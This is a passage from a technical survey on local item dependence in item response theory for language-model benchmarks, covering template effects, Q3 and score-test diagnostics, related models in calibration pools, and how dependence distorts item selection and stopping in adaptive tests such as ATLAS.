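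Neither remedy works for γ. It is the same for every clone that a model answers, so adding clones doesn't average it out. Calibration can show that a clone is hard for models in general, but not whether a new model will be unusually good or bad at the whole family. A test with cloned items may need a combined statistical model, with a distribution of difficulties within each family and a γ for each language model and template.

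A family's average difficulty, like a format shift common to all models, is part of the item difficulties b, so it causes no dependence. But experiments on a single model cannot distinguish a template that is hard for all models from a negative γ.

### When one answer affects the next

The answer to one question about a passage may also directly affect the answer to another, for instance if the second question uses the result of the first. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) describes earlier models of this dependence, including one by Andrich and Kreiner (2010) that changes the Rasch model so that the probability of success on an item depends on the answer to a previous one. *Bayesian Modeling of Local Item Dependence in IRT Testlet Data* (2026) uses antedependence models, in which each observation in an ordered series depends on those just before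 it.

Such models suit questions that a language model answers in sequence within one conversation. When each question is sent in a separate request, dependence more plausibly comes from a shared γ.

As with repeats in one conversation, a long testlet loses much less information when each answer depends only on the one before it than when all the answers share an effect γ. If neighbouring answers have a correlation of 0.19 in both cases, a hundred answers carry as much information as nearly 70 independent ones in the first case, but only 5.1 with a shared γ.

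### Agreement within templates in experiments

No study appears to have estimated σ² for language models that solve templated items. Published experiments report how closely answers agree within templates, but some of this agreement usually comes from the difficulty that items from the same template share.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the downside of using few templates. Qiu ran Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on problems from 250 templates derived from the GSM-Symbolic questions, then repeatedly drew 100-problem tests with the same mix of difficulty levels but different numbers of templates. Each problem's score was the model's success rate over 16 attempts.

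| Templates | Variants per template | Standard deviation of the test score, in percentage points | How often a nominal 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The nominal intervals, which treat problems as independent, stayed almost the same width throughout. Templates explained between 74% and 84% of the variance in success rates, depending on the difficulty level. With a correlation of 0.74 between variants, ten variants of one template provide as much information about the average score as 1.3 independent problems.

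These figures greatly overstate the problem for an ability estimate, because they include the templates' shared difficulty. That difficulty also largely cancels when an evaluator compares two models on the same templates. This leaves only γ, which Qiu's experiment cannot measure because it used one model.

In Qiu's analysis of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, apparent dependence between items came from changes in the composition of the test. Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty level, treated the groups as templates, and drew tests from 12 of the 35 groups. Nominal 95% intervals contained the pool score only 58% of the time. When every test had the same mix of subjects and levels, the figure rose to 99%.

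Results from many systems make it easier to separate dependence from difficulty. Qiu examined 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. For the median submission, repositories explained 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. Qiu then sorted the tasks into three difficulty levels according to how often other submissions solved them. After adjustment for these levels, the median correlation within repositories was only 0.012. For items with a = 1.5 and P = 0.5, this corresponds to a σ² of about 0.02. If the 40-item test had four groups of ten, that σ² would raise its standard error from 0.211 to about 0.22. Three levels are a crude adjustment, so some of the remaining correlation may still be due to difficulty. But tasks from one repository are much less alike than variants of one template, so σ² could be far larger for templates.

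Enevoldsen and colleagues tested 46 configurations of open models and analysed how the numbers of templates and variants affect the error in a model's accuracy in one language. With 20 variants per template, differences between templates accounted for 93% of the error variance. Going from 10 variants to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3%, and even unlimited variants would have reduced it by no more than another 3.4%.

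The 93% implies a correlation of about 0.40 between a model's single answers to two variants of one template. This is lower than Qiu's 0.74 partly because single answers have more sampling noise than averages over 16 attempts. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimated that the templates' shared difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.209 logits. Normally distributed difficulties with that spread can produce a correlation of at most about 0.22, or roughly 0.3 if each template's difficulty also varies between languages.

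The remaining correlation may reflect differences in which templates each model can solve, though templates with unequal discriminations would also contribute. For comparison, σ² = 0.5 in the 40-item example produces a correlation of about 0.19 at fixed ability, so a value of that order is possible for such templates. A direct estimate would require a statistical model with a term for each combination of language model and template, which the study's design allows. The result might not apply to frontier models, which solve nearly all school mathematics problems.

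*The Machine's Internal Clock* includes a term for each model–template pair in its comparison of language models with people. But its items are questions with no right answer about which of two events felt longer, so the variance of that term would not be a σ² for ability.

*VAR-MATH* (2025) avoids dependence within templates by giving each family of variants a single score. A model gets credit for a problem only if it solves all of the problem's variants (up to five). The score therefore depends on how much the model tends to get variants right or wrong together, as well as on its accuracy. A model that solves each of five variants with probability 0.8 gets credit 33% of the time if its answers are independent, but 80% of the time if it always solves all five or none.

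## How dependence is detected and how much has been found in language model benchmarks

Analysts can look for local dependence without knowing which items share a template, using only the table of answers from calibration.

### Yen's Q3 on a small table

Wendy Yen proposed Q3, the residual check mentioned earlier, in 1984. Q3 is the correlation between the residuals of two items. A residual is the score on an item (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the probability of a right answer under the fitted model. Suppose eight language models answer two items of equal difficulty. The fitted model gives the four weaker ones a 0.25 probability of answering each item correctly and the four stronger ones 0.75.

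| Model | Predicted probability | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Residual 1 | Residual 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| E | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.1875 |
| F | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.1875 |
| G | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
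| H | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Each item's residuals sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1.5. The products of the two items' residuals sum to 0.5, so Q3 = 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. The ordinary correlation between the two columns of answers is higher, at 0.50, because it includes the difference in ability between the two groups.

A Q3 of 0.33 from eight models does not establish dependence, because independent items could easily produce a value that large by chance. For independent items, the standard deviation of a correlation over N models is roughly 1/√N, which is 0.35 for eight models and 0.016 for 4,000.

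### The negative bias and the usual cut-offs

The example took the predicted probabilities as known. In practice the analyst estimates ability from the same answers, and this pushes Q3 below zero. In the Rasch model, for instance, the maximum-likelihood ability is the one at which the predicted number of right answers equals the actual number. A model's residuals therefore sum to 0 over the items, so a positive residual on one item requires negative ones elsewhere. If n items have residual variance v and average covariance c, then

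variance of the sum = nv + n(n − 1)c = 0

and the average correlation c/v is −1/(n − 1). That is −0.25 for five items, −0.026 for 40 and −0.001 for 1,000.

Analysts therefore often subtract the average Q3 over all pairs, an adjustment for which Li and colleagues cite Christensen and others (2017). Analysts commonly flag a pair if its adjusted Q3 exceeds 0.20 or, more leniently, 0.30.

Dependence below these cut-offs can still make the nominal standard error much too small. In the earlier test with ten items from each of four templates and σ² = 0.5, the true standard error was nearly twice the nominal one, although two answers from one template had a correlation of only 0.19 at fixed ability. Estimating ability from the 40 answers absorbs their average residual, which lowers the correlation to about 0.13 within templates and −0.07 between them. The average over all pairs is −0.026, the same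 as for independent items. Subtracting this average gives an adjusted Q3 of about 0.16 within a template, so an analyst with a large sample of models would flag almost no pairs.

### The ATLAS check

Li and colleagues computed Q3 for the five item banks of their adaptive testing system, ATLAS. They had calibrated each bank on 3,467 to 4,680 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

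| Benchmark | Task | Items | Mean Q3 | 99th percentile of adjusted Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Completing everyday descriptions | 5,600 | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 627 | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | Science questions | 839 | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
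| WinoGrande | Resolving pronouns | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well at the level of whole benchmarks. The better evidence for this is the small share of item pairs above the cut-offs. The means near zero are weak evidence, because estimating ability from the same answers pulls the mean towards zero however dependent the items are.

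But a small share of pairs can involve many items. If the 2.1% for TruthfulQA applies to the whole bank, an average item exceeds 0.20 with about 13 of the other 626 items. A bank made up of 14-item families would have the same share of dependent pairs. For HellaSwag, 1% of pairs is an average of 56 partners per item. These percentages aren't enough to determine whether the dependent pairs form families, belong to a few unusual items or are scattered over the bank.

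The result also depends on which pairs of items Li and colleagues compared. To save computation, they divided each bank into between 6 and 50 subsets of at least 100 items, calibrated each subset separately, and then aligned the scales using the models, which had all answered every item. They don't specify whether the Q3 check included pairs from different subsets. If it didn't, they compared each TruthfulQA item with only about 100 others, and 2.1% of those is about two items. They had also already removed items that nearly all models solved and items only weakly related to the total score, so the results apply to the filtered banks.

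An overall fit index can look acceptable even when some pairs of items are clearly dependent. Li and colleagues report the RMSEA for five benchmarks, which measures misfit in the frequencies of answers to single items and pairs of items. GSM8K, which had the fewest dependent pairs, had the lowest RMSEA (0.044), and TruthfulQA, which had the most, had the highest (0.069). All five values were below 0.08, a common limit for acceptable fit.

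Their explanation for the dependent pairs, shared templates or topics, is a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing the content of the flagged pairs with that of other pairs.

### Tetrachoric correlations and faulty questions

Q3 requires ability estimates, but another check, the tetrachoric correlation, uses the answers directly. It assumes that each item has an underlying normally distributed variable and that a model answers correctly when this variable exceeds a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two items' variables that reproduces the observed counts. In the table of eight models, three solved both items, three solved neither, and one solved each item alone. The tetrachoric correlation is therefore 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the answers themselves.

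Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used these correlations to look for faulty questions. They start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that score contains all the information about ability and local independence holds, the items must follow the Rasch model. The covariance between two items over the whole pool of models then has two parts:

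covariance of the answers = covariance of the two solve probabilities + average covariance at fixed ability

Under local independence, two items' scores have zero covariance at any fixed ability. The covariance that comes from differences in ability can't be negative, because both solve probabilities rise with ability. A clearly negative correlation between the two items' scores therefore shows that some assumption has failed.

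An assumption other than local independence may have failed. If the answer key is wrong, for example, strong models may be marked wrong more often than weak ones, so the chance of being marked correct falls as ability rises. Truong and colleagues also show that two items can be negatively correlated even when local independence holds, if they depend on several skills in conflicting ways. They designed their method to guide human reviewers, and on nine benchmarks reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions it flagged.

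The sign of the correlation between two items is a weak test of local independence. A template effect makes the correlation more positive, so items that share a template pass. Negative dependence can also go undetected, because differences in ability make items correlate positively. In the usual population, these differences alone give two items with a = 1.5 and b = 0 a correlation of about 0.29. In the earlier example, a memorised source question and its variant had a correlation of −0.18 at fixed ability. If two items with a = 1.5 and b = 0 had that correlation at every ability, their overall correlation would still be about 0.16.

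### Score tests

Tetrachoric correlations become more useful when an analyst compares them with the predictions of a fitted model. A score test measures how quickly the fit would improve if two items' residuals could covary. The analyst fits only the simpler model, in which all residual covariances are 0, and then tests each pair:

1. Compute U, the slope of the log-likelihood as the pair's residual covariance moves away from 0. If 0 is the right value, U should differ from 0 only by chance.
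2. Compute I, the information about that covariance that remains after the model's other parameters adjust.
3. Calculate U²/I, called the modification index. Under local independence it exceeds 3.84 for about 5% of pairs.
4. Calculate U/I, which estimates the covariance itself. Dividing by the residual standard deviations turns it into an estimated residual correlation, the standardized expected parameter change or SEPC.

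If U = 60 and I = 600, the modification index is 3,600/600 = 6 and the estimated covariance is 60/600 = 0.1.

For the same amount of dependence, the index grows with the number of models. If the latent variables were directly observable, a residual correlation of 0.036 would be significant with 3,000 unrelated models. Right-or-wrong answers carry less information, so the smallest significant correlation is somewhat larger in practice, but a significant result can still reflect a weak association. Testing every pair of items also produces false positives. Sixty items form 1,770 pairs, and about 89 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

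### Six structures in *AI Cartography*

Hardy and colleagues applied score tests to 4,287 submissions to a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its six benchmarks contain about 20,700 items, too many to fit at once, so they drew random sets of items from every benchmark 400 times. They fitted six models of the underlying abilities to each set and combined the results, which reduces the influence of chance findings in any one set.

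They also repeated the fits after shuffling the benchmark labels, so that an item from a mathematics benchmark might be labeled as instruction-following. If the labels capture real groups, shuffling should make the fit much worse. The comparative fit index (CFI) equals 1 for perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than treating all items as unrelated. The usual standard is a CFI of at least 0.95.

| Structure | Assumption | CFI | CFI with shuffled labels | SRMR |
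|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| General factor | One ability explains all items | 0.76 | Unaffected | 0.13 |
| Hierarchy | A general ability acts through benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Correlated factors | Benchmark abilities can be correlated | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Bifactor | A general ability, plus an unrelated trait for each benchmark | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
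| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark traits can be correlated | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

Residual associations between item pairs persisted under every structure. Hardy and colleagues plot the SEPCs by pairs of benchmarks. The SRMR in the last column is the typical difference between an observed and a predicted correlation, and it gives a rough idea of the overall size of the residual associations. The usual limit is 0.08, but even the most flexible structure had an SRMR of about 0.10. Part of this is sampling error, and the SRMR includes errors in both directions, so it isn't an estimate of the dependence in an average pair.

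The shuffled fits make it hard to attribute the associations to the benchmarks. Moving from one general ability to the correlated bifactor structure raises the CFI by 0.13, but about 0.11 of that gain remains when the groups are meaningless, so most of the improvement comes from the structure's extra flexibility. Items are also linked across benchmarks, possibly because they share an answer format or require overlapping skills. Hardy and colleagues stress that a large modification index does not identify the cause.

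The structures generally underestimated the links between items from different benchmarks. The clearest exception was the link between IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning with several pieces of information. The structures overestimated this link. In a separate regression, models with a chat template scored much higher on the trait specific to IFEval and lower on the one specific to MuSR, although the MuSR result was less stable. This may explain the overestimate. If training for instruction following shifts the two traits in opposite directions, a single ability will describe such models poorly.

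### Simulated data as a reference

Fixed cut-offs do not account for the length of the test or the number of test-takers. An analyst can instead simulate data that satisfy local independence and see how large the statistics become by chance, a procedure called a parametric bootstrap. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, used it on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading responses to tasks with no single right answer. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response met each criterion. Their item response model treats each response as a test-taker, each criterion as an item, and the quality of the response as the test-taker's ability.

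They also changed how Q3 treats ability. When they compared two criteria, they estimated quality from all the others. This prevents the built-in negative correlation but creates a positive one, because both residuals now contain the same error. If the other criteria underrate a response, its residuals on both of the compared criteria tend to be too high. The bootstrap corrects for this bias as follows:

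1. Fit the difficulty and discrimination of each criterion, and the distribution of quality, to 48 responses to one prompt.
2. Simulate ten new tables of verdicts from the fitted values, drawing each verdict independently given quality.
3. Refit the model to each simulated table and recompute Q3 in exactly the same way.
4. Flag a real pair if its Q3, ignoring the sign, exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated values. Under local independence, this flags 5% of pairs.

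| Dataset | Mean Q3, real | Mean Q3, simulated | Pairs flagged as positive | Pairs flagged as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.017 | 0.018 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Science | 0.034 | 0.038 | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| RaR Science | 0.068 | 0.108 | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| RubricBench | 0.062 | 0.078 | 5.1% | 7.5% |

The mean for RaR Science, 0.068, is lower than the 0.108 that the simulation gives for independent verdicts, so it is not evidence of positive dependence even though it is above zero. The flagged pairs do indicate some dependence, since they make up between 12% and 17% of all pairs, compared with the 5% expected from independent verdicts. Many of them are negative, meaning that the two verdicts agree less often than response quality predicts. Trade-offs between criteria may be one reason, since a response that covers every detail may fail a criterion that asks for brevity.

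Yazdani and colleagues then tested whether similar criteria are redundant. They measured the similarity of two criteria by their shared words, giving less weight to words that appear in many rubrics. Among the least similar pairs, positive flags were as common in the real verdicts as in the simulated ones, 3.7% on average. Among the most similar, they were more common on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Most similar pairs flagged as positive | Same, simulated |
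|---|---|---|
| Medical | 23.5% | 11.6% |
| Science | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| RaR Science | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| RubricBench | 16.4% | 10.7% |

Testing Li and colleagues' conjecture about benchmarks would require this kind of comparison. The result supports the view that shared content causes dependence, though the difference is modest for RaR Science and most similar pairs were not flagged. With 48 responses, each Q3 has a sampling error of about 0.14, so the test will miss much of the weaker dependence. The result may not carry over to benchmarks, where two questions rarely overlap as much as two criteria for grading the same response.

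Yazdani and colleagues found that quality explained between 73% and 85% of the mutual information between pairs of verdicts, which measures how much knowing one verdict helps predict the other. They concluded that a single quality is a reasonable approximation and suggested modelling the remaining dependence explicitly.

### Related models in the calibration pool

The sampling errors quoted for the leaderboard studies were calculated as if the models were unrelated. Hardy and colleagues note that many submissions are fine-tunes of a few base models, merges of existing models, or quantized copies (the same model stored at lower numerical precision). They call this pseudo-replication because near-copies of one model count as separate test-takers but add little independent evidence.

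Suppose a pool of 4,000 models consists of 40 families, each with 100 members that answer identically. For independent items, Q3 then has a standard deviation of about 1/√40 = 0.16, compared with 0.016 if all 4,000 models answered independently. About 10% of pairs of independent items would have a Q3 above 0.20 by chance. Two unrelated questions may seem dependent only because a few large families happen to solve both.

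This could affect the ATLAS results. If the actual number of models were all unrelated, chance would put the 99th percentile of Q3 at about 0.04, far below the observed values. But chance would produce the 0.257 observed for TruthfulQA with about 80 unrelated models, and the 0.144 observed for GSM8K with about 260. Models in the same family don't answer identically, so the effective number of models is surely higher than the number of families. Without an estimate of that effective number, nobody can tell how many of the flagged pairs reflect a lasting link between the items.

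Hardy and colleagues' 400 draws don't remove the problem, because each draw selects new items but keeps largely the same models. An association caused by one large model family can therefore appear in every draw. Their residual tests have no term for the contributor of each model, although their later regression does. In that regression, differences between contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in benchmark scores, compared with 4% for architecture. A parametric bootstrap that simulated thousands of unrelated models wouldn't remove the problem either.

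An analyst could instead keep one model from each family, or resample whole families and see how much Q3 changes. They could also estimate Q3 in some families and check whether the same item pairs have extreme values in the rest. Li and colleagues tested whether item parameters carry over to families left out of the calibration, and found that they do, reasonably well. That supports applying the estimated difficulties and discriminations to new families, but residual correlations might still differ between families.

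Shared ancestry can also cause genuine dependence. If a base model was trained on the source of a group of questions, its fine-tunes may all do unusually well on that group. The association would then persist in new models in the same family, but not in models from other laboratories.

### Why the leaderboard studies differ

Li and colleagues found that only a small share of pairs were strongly dependent, while Hardy and colleagues regard dependence as a threat to using benchmarks as measuring instruments. They can both be right, because the two studies have no benchmark in common, and Li and colleagues fitted a separate ability to each benchmark, so their check could not detect links between benchmarks. An evaluator who reports one ability for several benchmarks has more reason to worry about Hardy and colleagues' result than one who tests on GSM8K alone.

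The statistics are also on different scales. An SEPC is a correlation between latent variables, while Q3 is a correlation between right-or-wrong residuals. A latent residual correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a Q3 of about 0.19 if models solve each item half the time, and about 0.13 if they solve each item 10% of the time. The same pair of items could therefore be highly significant in a score test and still have a Q3 below the 0.20 cut-off.

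### Limits of a single table of answers

A table with one answer per model and item, all in one prompt format, cannot reveal a uniform format shift or unrelated model-by-item effects. Q3 could therefore be close to its expected value for every pair of items even if repeated answers to the same item had a correlation of 0.36.

Yazdani and colleagues did repeat the judging, obtaining three verdicts each on a large sample of responses and criteria. Individual verdicts differed from the majority only 1.3% of the time. As with the image judges discussed earlier, this consistency doesn't rule out a lasting bias that could be mistaken for quality.

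All these diagnostics also average over the pool, so they can miss dependence that is severe for only a few models. Suppose 5% of the models at a given ability have trained on a block of items and solve each with probability 0.95, while the rest solve each with probability 0.5. Among models of that ability, two items from the block then have a correlation of only 0.04, well below any usual cut-off. But an evaluator who tests one of the contaminated models on 40 of these items, each with a = 1.5, will overestimate its ability by about two units.

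## What dependence does to item selection and stopping in an adaptive test

An adaptive test relies on calibrated item parameters and often on nominal standard errors, so unnoticed dependence can change which items a model receives and how many. Adaptive selection may also seem to create dependence, because each answer affects which item comes next.

### Choosing items from earlier answers

Choosing items based on earlier answers does not in itself violate local independence. Mislevy and Chang (1998) explain in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* that the usual definition applies to fixed tests and only appears to give wrong probabilities for adaptive ones. This apparent error disappears once the notation includes the item-selection rule.

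Suppose a test gives each model two items, and all items have a = 1.5. The first item has b = 0. A model that solves it receives a hard item with b = 1, and a model that fails it receives an easy one with b = −1. At θ = 0, a model solves the first item with probability 0.5 and the hard one with probability 0.182. It receives the hard item only after solving the first, so it solves both in 18.2% of the runs in which it receives the hard item. The product of the two probabilities is 0.091, so local independence seems to fail.

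But 0.091 is the probability, before the test begins, that the model solves the first item, receives the hard one and solves that too. For a longer test, the probability of the whole sequence is

P(items and answers | θ) = Π [ P(item k | earlier items and answers) × P(answer k | θ, item k) ]

where Π means the product over all steps k. The first factor describes the selection rule. It equals 1 for the chosen item if the rule always takes the most informative one, and 1/5 if the rule draws at random from the best five. Either way, it doesn't depend on θ once the earlier answers are known. As a function of θ, the whole expression is therefore proportional to the ordinary likelihood, and the analyst can estimate ability without modelling the selection.

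This holds only if the rule uses nothing beyond the recorded items and answers, the item parameters and random numbers. If an evaluator picks items because of a tip that the model trained on them, the selection carries information that the likelihood leaves out. The same happens if the evaluator uses an answer to choose the next item and then deletes it from the record. The chance of solving an item must also not depend on which items came before, and using a fresh conversation for each item ensures this. The argument also assumes local independence, because the second factor in the formula contains no earlier answers. Under a template effect, earlier answers to clones help predict the answer to the next one, so the formula is wrong whether the test is adaptive or fixed.

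### Inflated and flattened discriminations

Calibration is the first step that dependence can distort. In *Detecting Local Item Dependence in Polytomous Adaptive Data*, a dissertation on adaptive health questionnaires, Jessica Mislevy (2011) draws on several earlier studies to report that ignoring dependence typically makes discriminations, test information and score accuracy look higher than they are.

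Calibration infers ability from what the items have in common, so it absorbs a template effect γ that most of them share, just as it absorbs a uniform format shift. In the extreme case, where one template supplies almost the whole calibration set, the estimated ability is θ + γ. With σ² = 0.5, this sum has variance 1.5, and rescaling it to variance 1 multiplies the clones' discriminations by √1.5, so a true a of 1.2 becomes 1.47. An unrelated item with the same true a depends on θ alone, which is only part of the estimated ability, so its discrimination drops to about 0.88. When a model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, the clone appears to carry about 2.8 times as much information as the unrelated item, although it is the worse measure of θ.

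Dependence lowers the clones' estimated discrimination if they are a small part of a varied bank. The other items then define the ability, and γ flattens the clones' curves as a model-by-item effect does. In the same example, the estimate falls from 1.2 to about 1.04.

The size of the calibration set therefore matters as well as the size of the bank. Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS's items in separate subsets, so a family that is small in the whole bank could dominate one subset. Aligning the subsets wouldn't remove γ from that subset, because alignment only matches the average and spread of the models' abilities.

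A Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination, so dependence can't inflate the discrimination of particular items, but it can still make ability estimates seem more precise than they are. Baghaei (2008), in *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures*, notes that rescaling the abilities may remove some of the distortion that dependence causes, but that reliability stays artificially high and test-takers near a cut score are still affected.

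### Redundant items and early stopping

Information grows with the square of discrimination, so a rule that maximizes information tends to select items whose discrimination is inflated. Suppose that σ² = 0.5 and a bank contains 20 clones of one template and many unrelated items, all with a true discrimination of 1.2. Calibration has inflated the clones' discrimination to 1.8, as could happen with stronger dependence than in the earlier example. At even odds of a correct answer, the usual formula assigns each clone 0.81 units of information and each unrelated item 0.36. A clone therefore ranks above a perfectly matched unrelated item even if the clone's difficulty is one unit away from the current ability estimate. The test administers most of the clones before any other item.

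| Items in the test | Nominal standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clones, true a = 1.2, estimated a = 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 20 unrelated items, a = 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The clones' nominal information is 20 × 0.81 = 16.2, which gives 1/√16.2 = 0.25. Their true information about θ + γ is only 20 × 0.36 = 7.2, so the sampling variance is 0.14. Adding σ² gives 0.64, whose square root is 0.80. The evaluator sees the smaller nominal error and has no reason to suspect that the unrelated items would have measured ability more than twice as accurately. (The calculation assumes that the clones' difficulties vary enough to follow the estimate. If they were all equally difficult, the inflated discrimination would also pull the estimate towards that difficulty.)

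An adaptive test can also stop too early when it overestimates its information. With a target error of 0.25, the test ends after these 20 clones, whereas unrelated items would need 45 answers to reach the same target. Mislevy cites work by Fennessy (1995) for this effect in human testing. Some tests stop once the estimate is far enough from a pass mark. If the pass mark is 0 and the estimate is 0.5, a nominal error of 0.25 implies about 98% confidence that the model passes, but the true error of 0.80 implies about 73%.

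Flattened discriminations have the opposite effect on selection. If calibration gives the clones a = 1.04, each seems to carry a quarter less information than an equally difficult unrelated item, so the rule tends to avoid them. The harm from a template therefore depends partly on how much of the calibration set came from it. A rule can also favor clones whose discriminations aren't inflated, because items from one template often have similar difficulties. When the ability estimate is close to those difficulties, a Rasch-based rule will choose one clone after another.

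### Rules that can ask an item again

A rule that could re-ask items would reach any target for the nominal error. For an item with a = 1.5 and an even chance of success, each answer adds 0.5625 units of nominal information, so the nominal error is 0.1 after 178 answers and 0.01 after 17,778. But if repeats have the correlation of 0.36 used earlier, any number of them gives no more information than 2.78 independent answers, and the true error is about 0.80 in both cases.

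Greedy decoding makes the failure more obvious. Suppose a model always solves an item with b = 0 and always fails one with b = 0.5, and the bank has no items in between. The selection rule alternates between the two items, because each success raises the ability estimate and makes the harder item more informative, while each failure lowers it and makes the easier item more informative again. The estimate settles near 0.25. After about 184 answers the nominal standard error is 0.1, although the evaluator has learned only that the model can solve one item and not the other.

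### The rules of five adaptive systems

None of the current systems described here repeats an item within a test. They differ in how they choose new items and when they stop. ATLAS uses public benchmarks, as does Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses a confidential bank of 2,815 questions from China's national test for medical students. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* tests successive versions of a data-analysis agent on 519 questions, and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* ranks several models at once on tasks with continuous scores.

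| System | Response model | Next item | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Three-parameter | Random choice from the five most informative | Nominal error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with 30 to 500 items |
| Fluid Benchmarking | Two-parameter | Most informative | Fixed number of items, from 10 to 500 |
| Medical test | Two-parameter, calibrated on students | Most informative | Nominal error of 0.3 |
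| Production agent | Rasch, or two-parameter with several abilities | Most informative | Fixed number of questions |
| Adaptive ranker | One discrimination for all items | Most informative for the model under test | 95% confidence in the order of neighbouring models, or a spending limit |

Mislevy lists three established safeguards: removing dependent items from the bank, preventing them from appearing in the same test, and using a response model that allows for dependence. None of the five selection rules limits the number of items per template, and none of the response models has a term for a template effect, although some of the systems have partial protection.

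Li and colleagues draw at random from the five most informative items partly to avoid relying too much on particular types of item. This works if the five are varied, but if 20 clones head the list, the first 16 draws all produce clones. The 30-item minimum can delay a premature stop, but it doesn't correct the nominal error. Li and colleagues say that shortened benchmarks need explicit content balancing and that their framework could include it, but the published algorithm has no such constraint.

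Fluid Benchmarking can't stop too early, because its test length is fixed in advance. It can still select redundant items, because it always picks the item with the most information.

The medical system was calibrated on answers from more than 40,000 students, so dependence peculiar to language models could not have inflated its discriminations. The discriminations also vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.08 around a mean of 1.01, so there are few extreme values for the selection rule to favour. The paper's check of the students' answers for local dependence found no residual correlation above 0.20. That check can't rule out dependence among language models, which might, for example, have memorised a textbook chapter behind several questions.

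The adaptive ranker uses a single discrimination for all items, which also stops it from favouring items with inflated discrimination estimates. In the production study, the version with several abilities chooses the question that most reduces the uncertainty across all the abilities together, a criterion called D-optimality. If one of those abilities corresponds to a template effect, each clone makes the next one less valuable. But the rule may also use questions to measure the template effect, which matters little to an evaluator who only wants to measure a general ability.

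The production team chose fixed subsets over adaptive testing because they are simpler to operate. The team sorted the 519 questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took one question from each. This also happens to limit redundancy. With 100 groups, a family of 20 clones that are next to each other in the sorted order could contribute at most five questions.

### ATLAS's nominal errors

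The published ATLAS results allow a rough check of the nominal standard error. Li and colleagues compare each adaptive estimate with an estimate from the model's answers to the whole bank. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average absolute value would be 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 0.08. It should be slightly less in practice, because the whole-bank estimate includes the answers from the adaptive test. This check uses published averages, and Li and colleagues did not present it as a test of local independence.

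The table shows the results for a target of 0.1. The two columns on the right give the standard deviation of the absolute errors. The first is calculated from the published uncertainties and numbers of models, and the second is the value expected for normal errors with the same average.

| Benchmark | Average number of items | Mean absolute error | Spread of absolute errors | Spread if errors were normal |
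|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The errors on ARC and TruthfulQA roughly agree with the target. On the other three benchmarks they are nearly twice as large as expected, which is consistent with redundant items and inflated discriminations. The gain over random selection also varies. On GSM8K, 100 randomly chosen items gave the same average error as the 70 chosen by ATLAS, whereas on ARC the random items gave an error of 0.183, more than twice ATLAS's 0.084.

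Dependence is only one possible cause of the excess error, and on HellaSwag most of the excess comes from the choice of reference. ATLAS estimates ability by averaging over the abilities that fit the answers, with a prior distribution that favours ordinary values. The whole-bank reference uses a corrected form of maximum likelihood. When Li and colleagues used ATLAS's method for both, the error on HellaSwag fell from 0.157 to 0.087. With 5,600 items, the two methods should give nearly the same estimates if the response model fits, so this large difference also needs explaining. The errors on WinoGrande and GSM8K fell only to 0.136 and 0.138.

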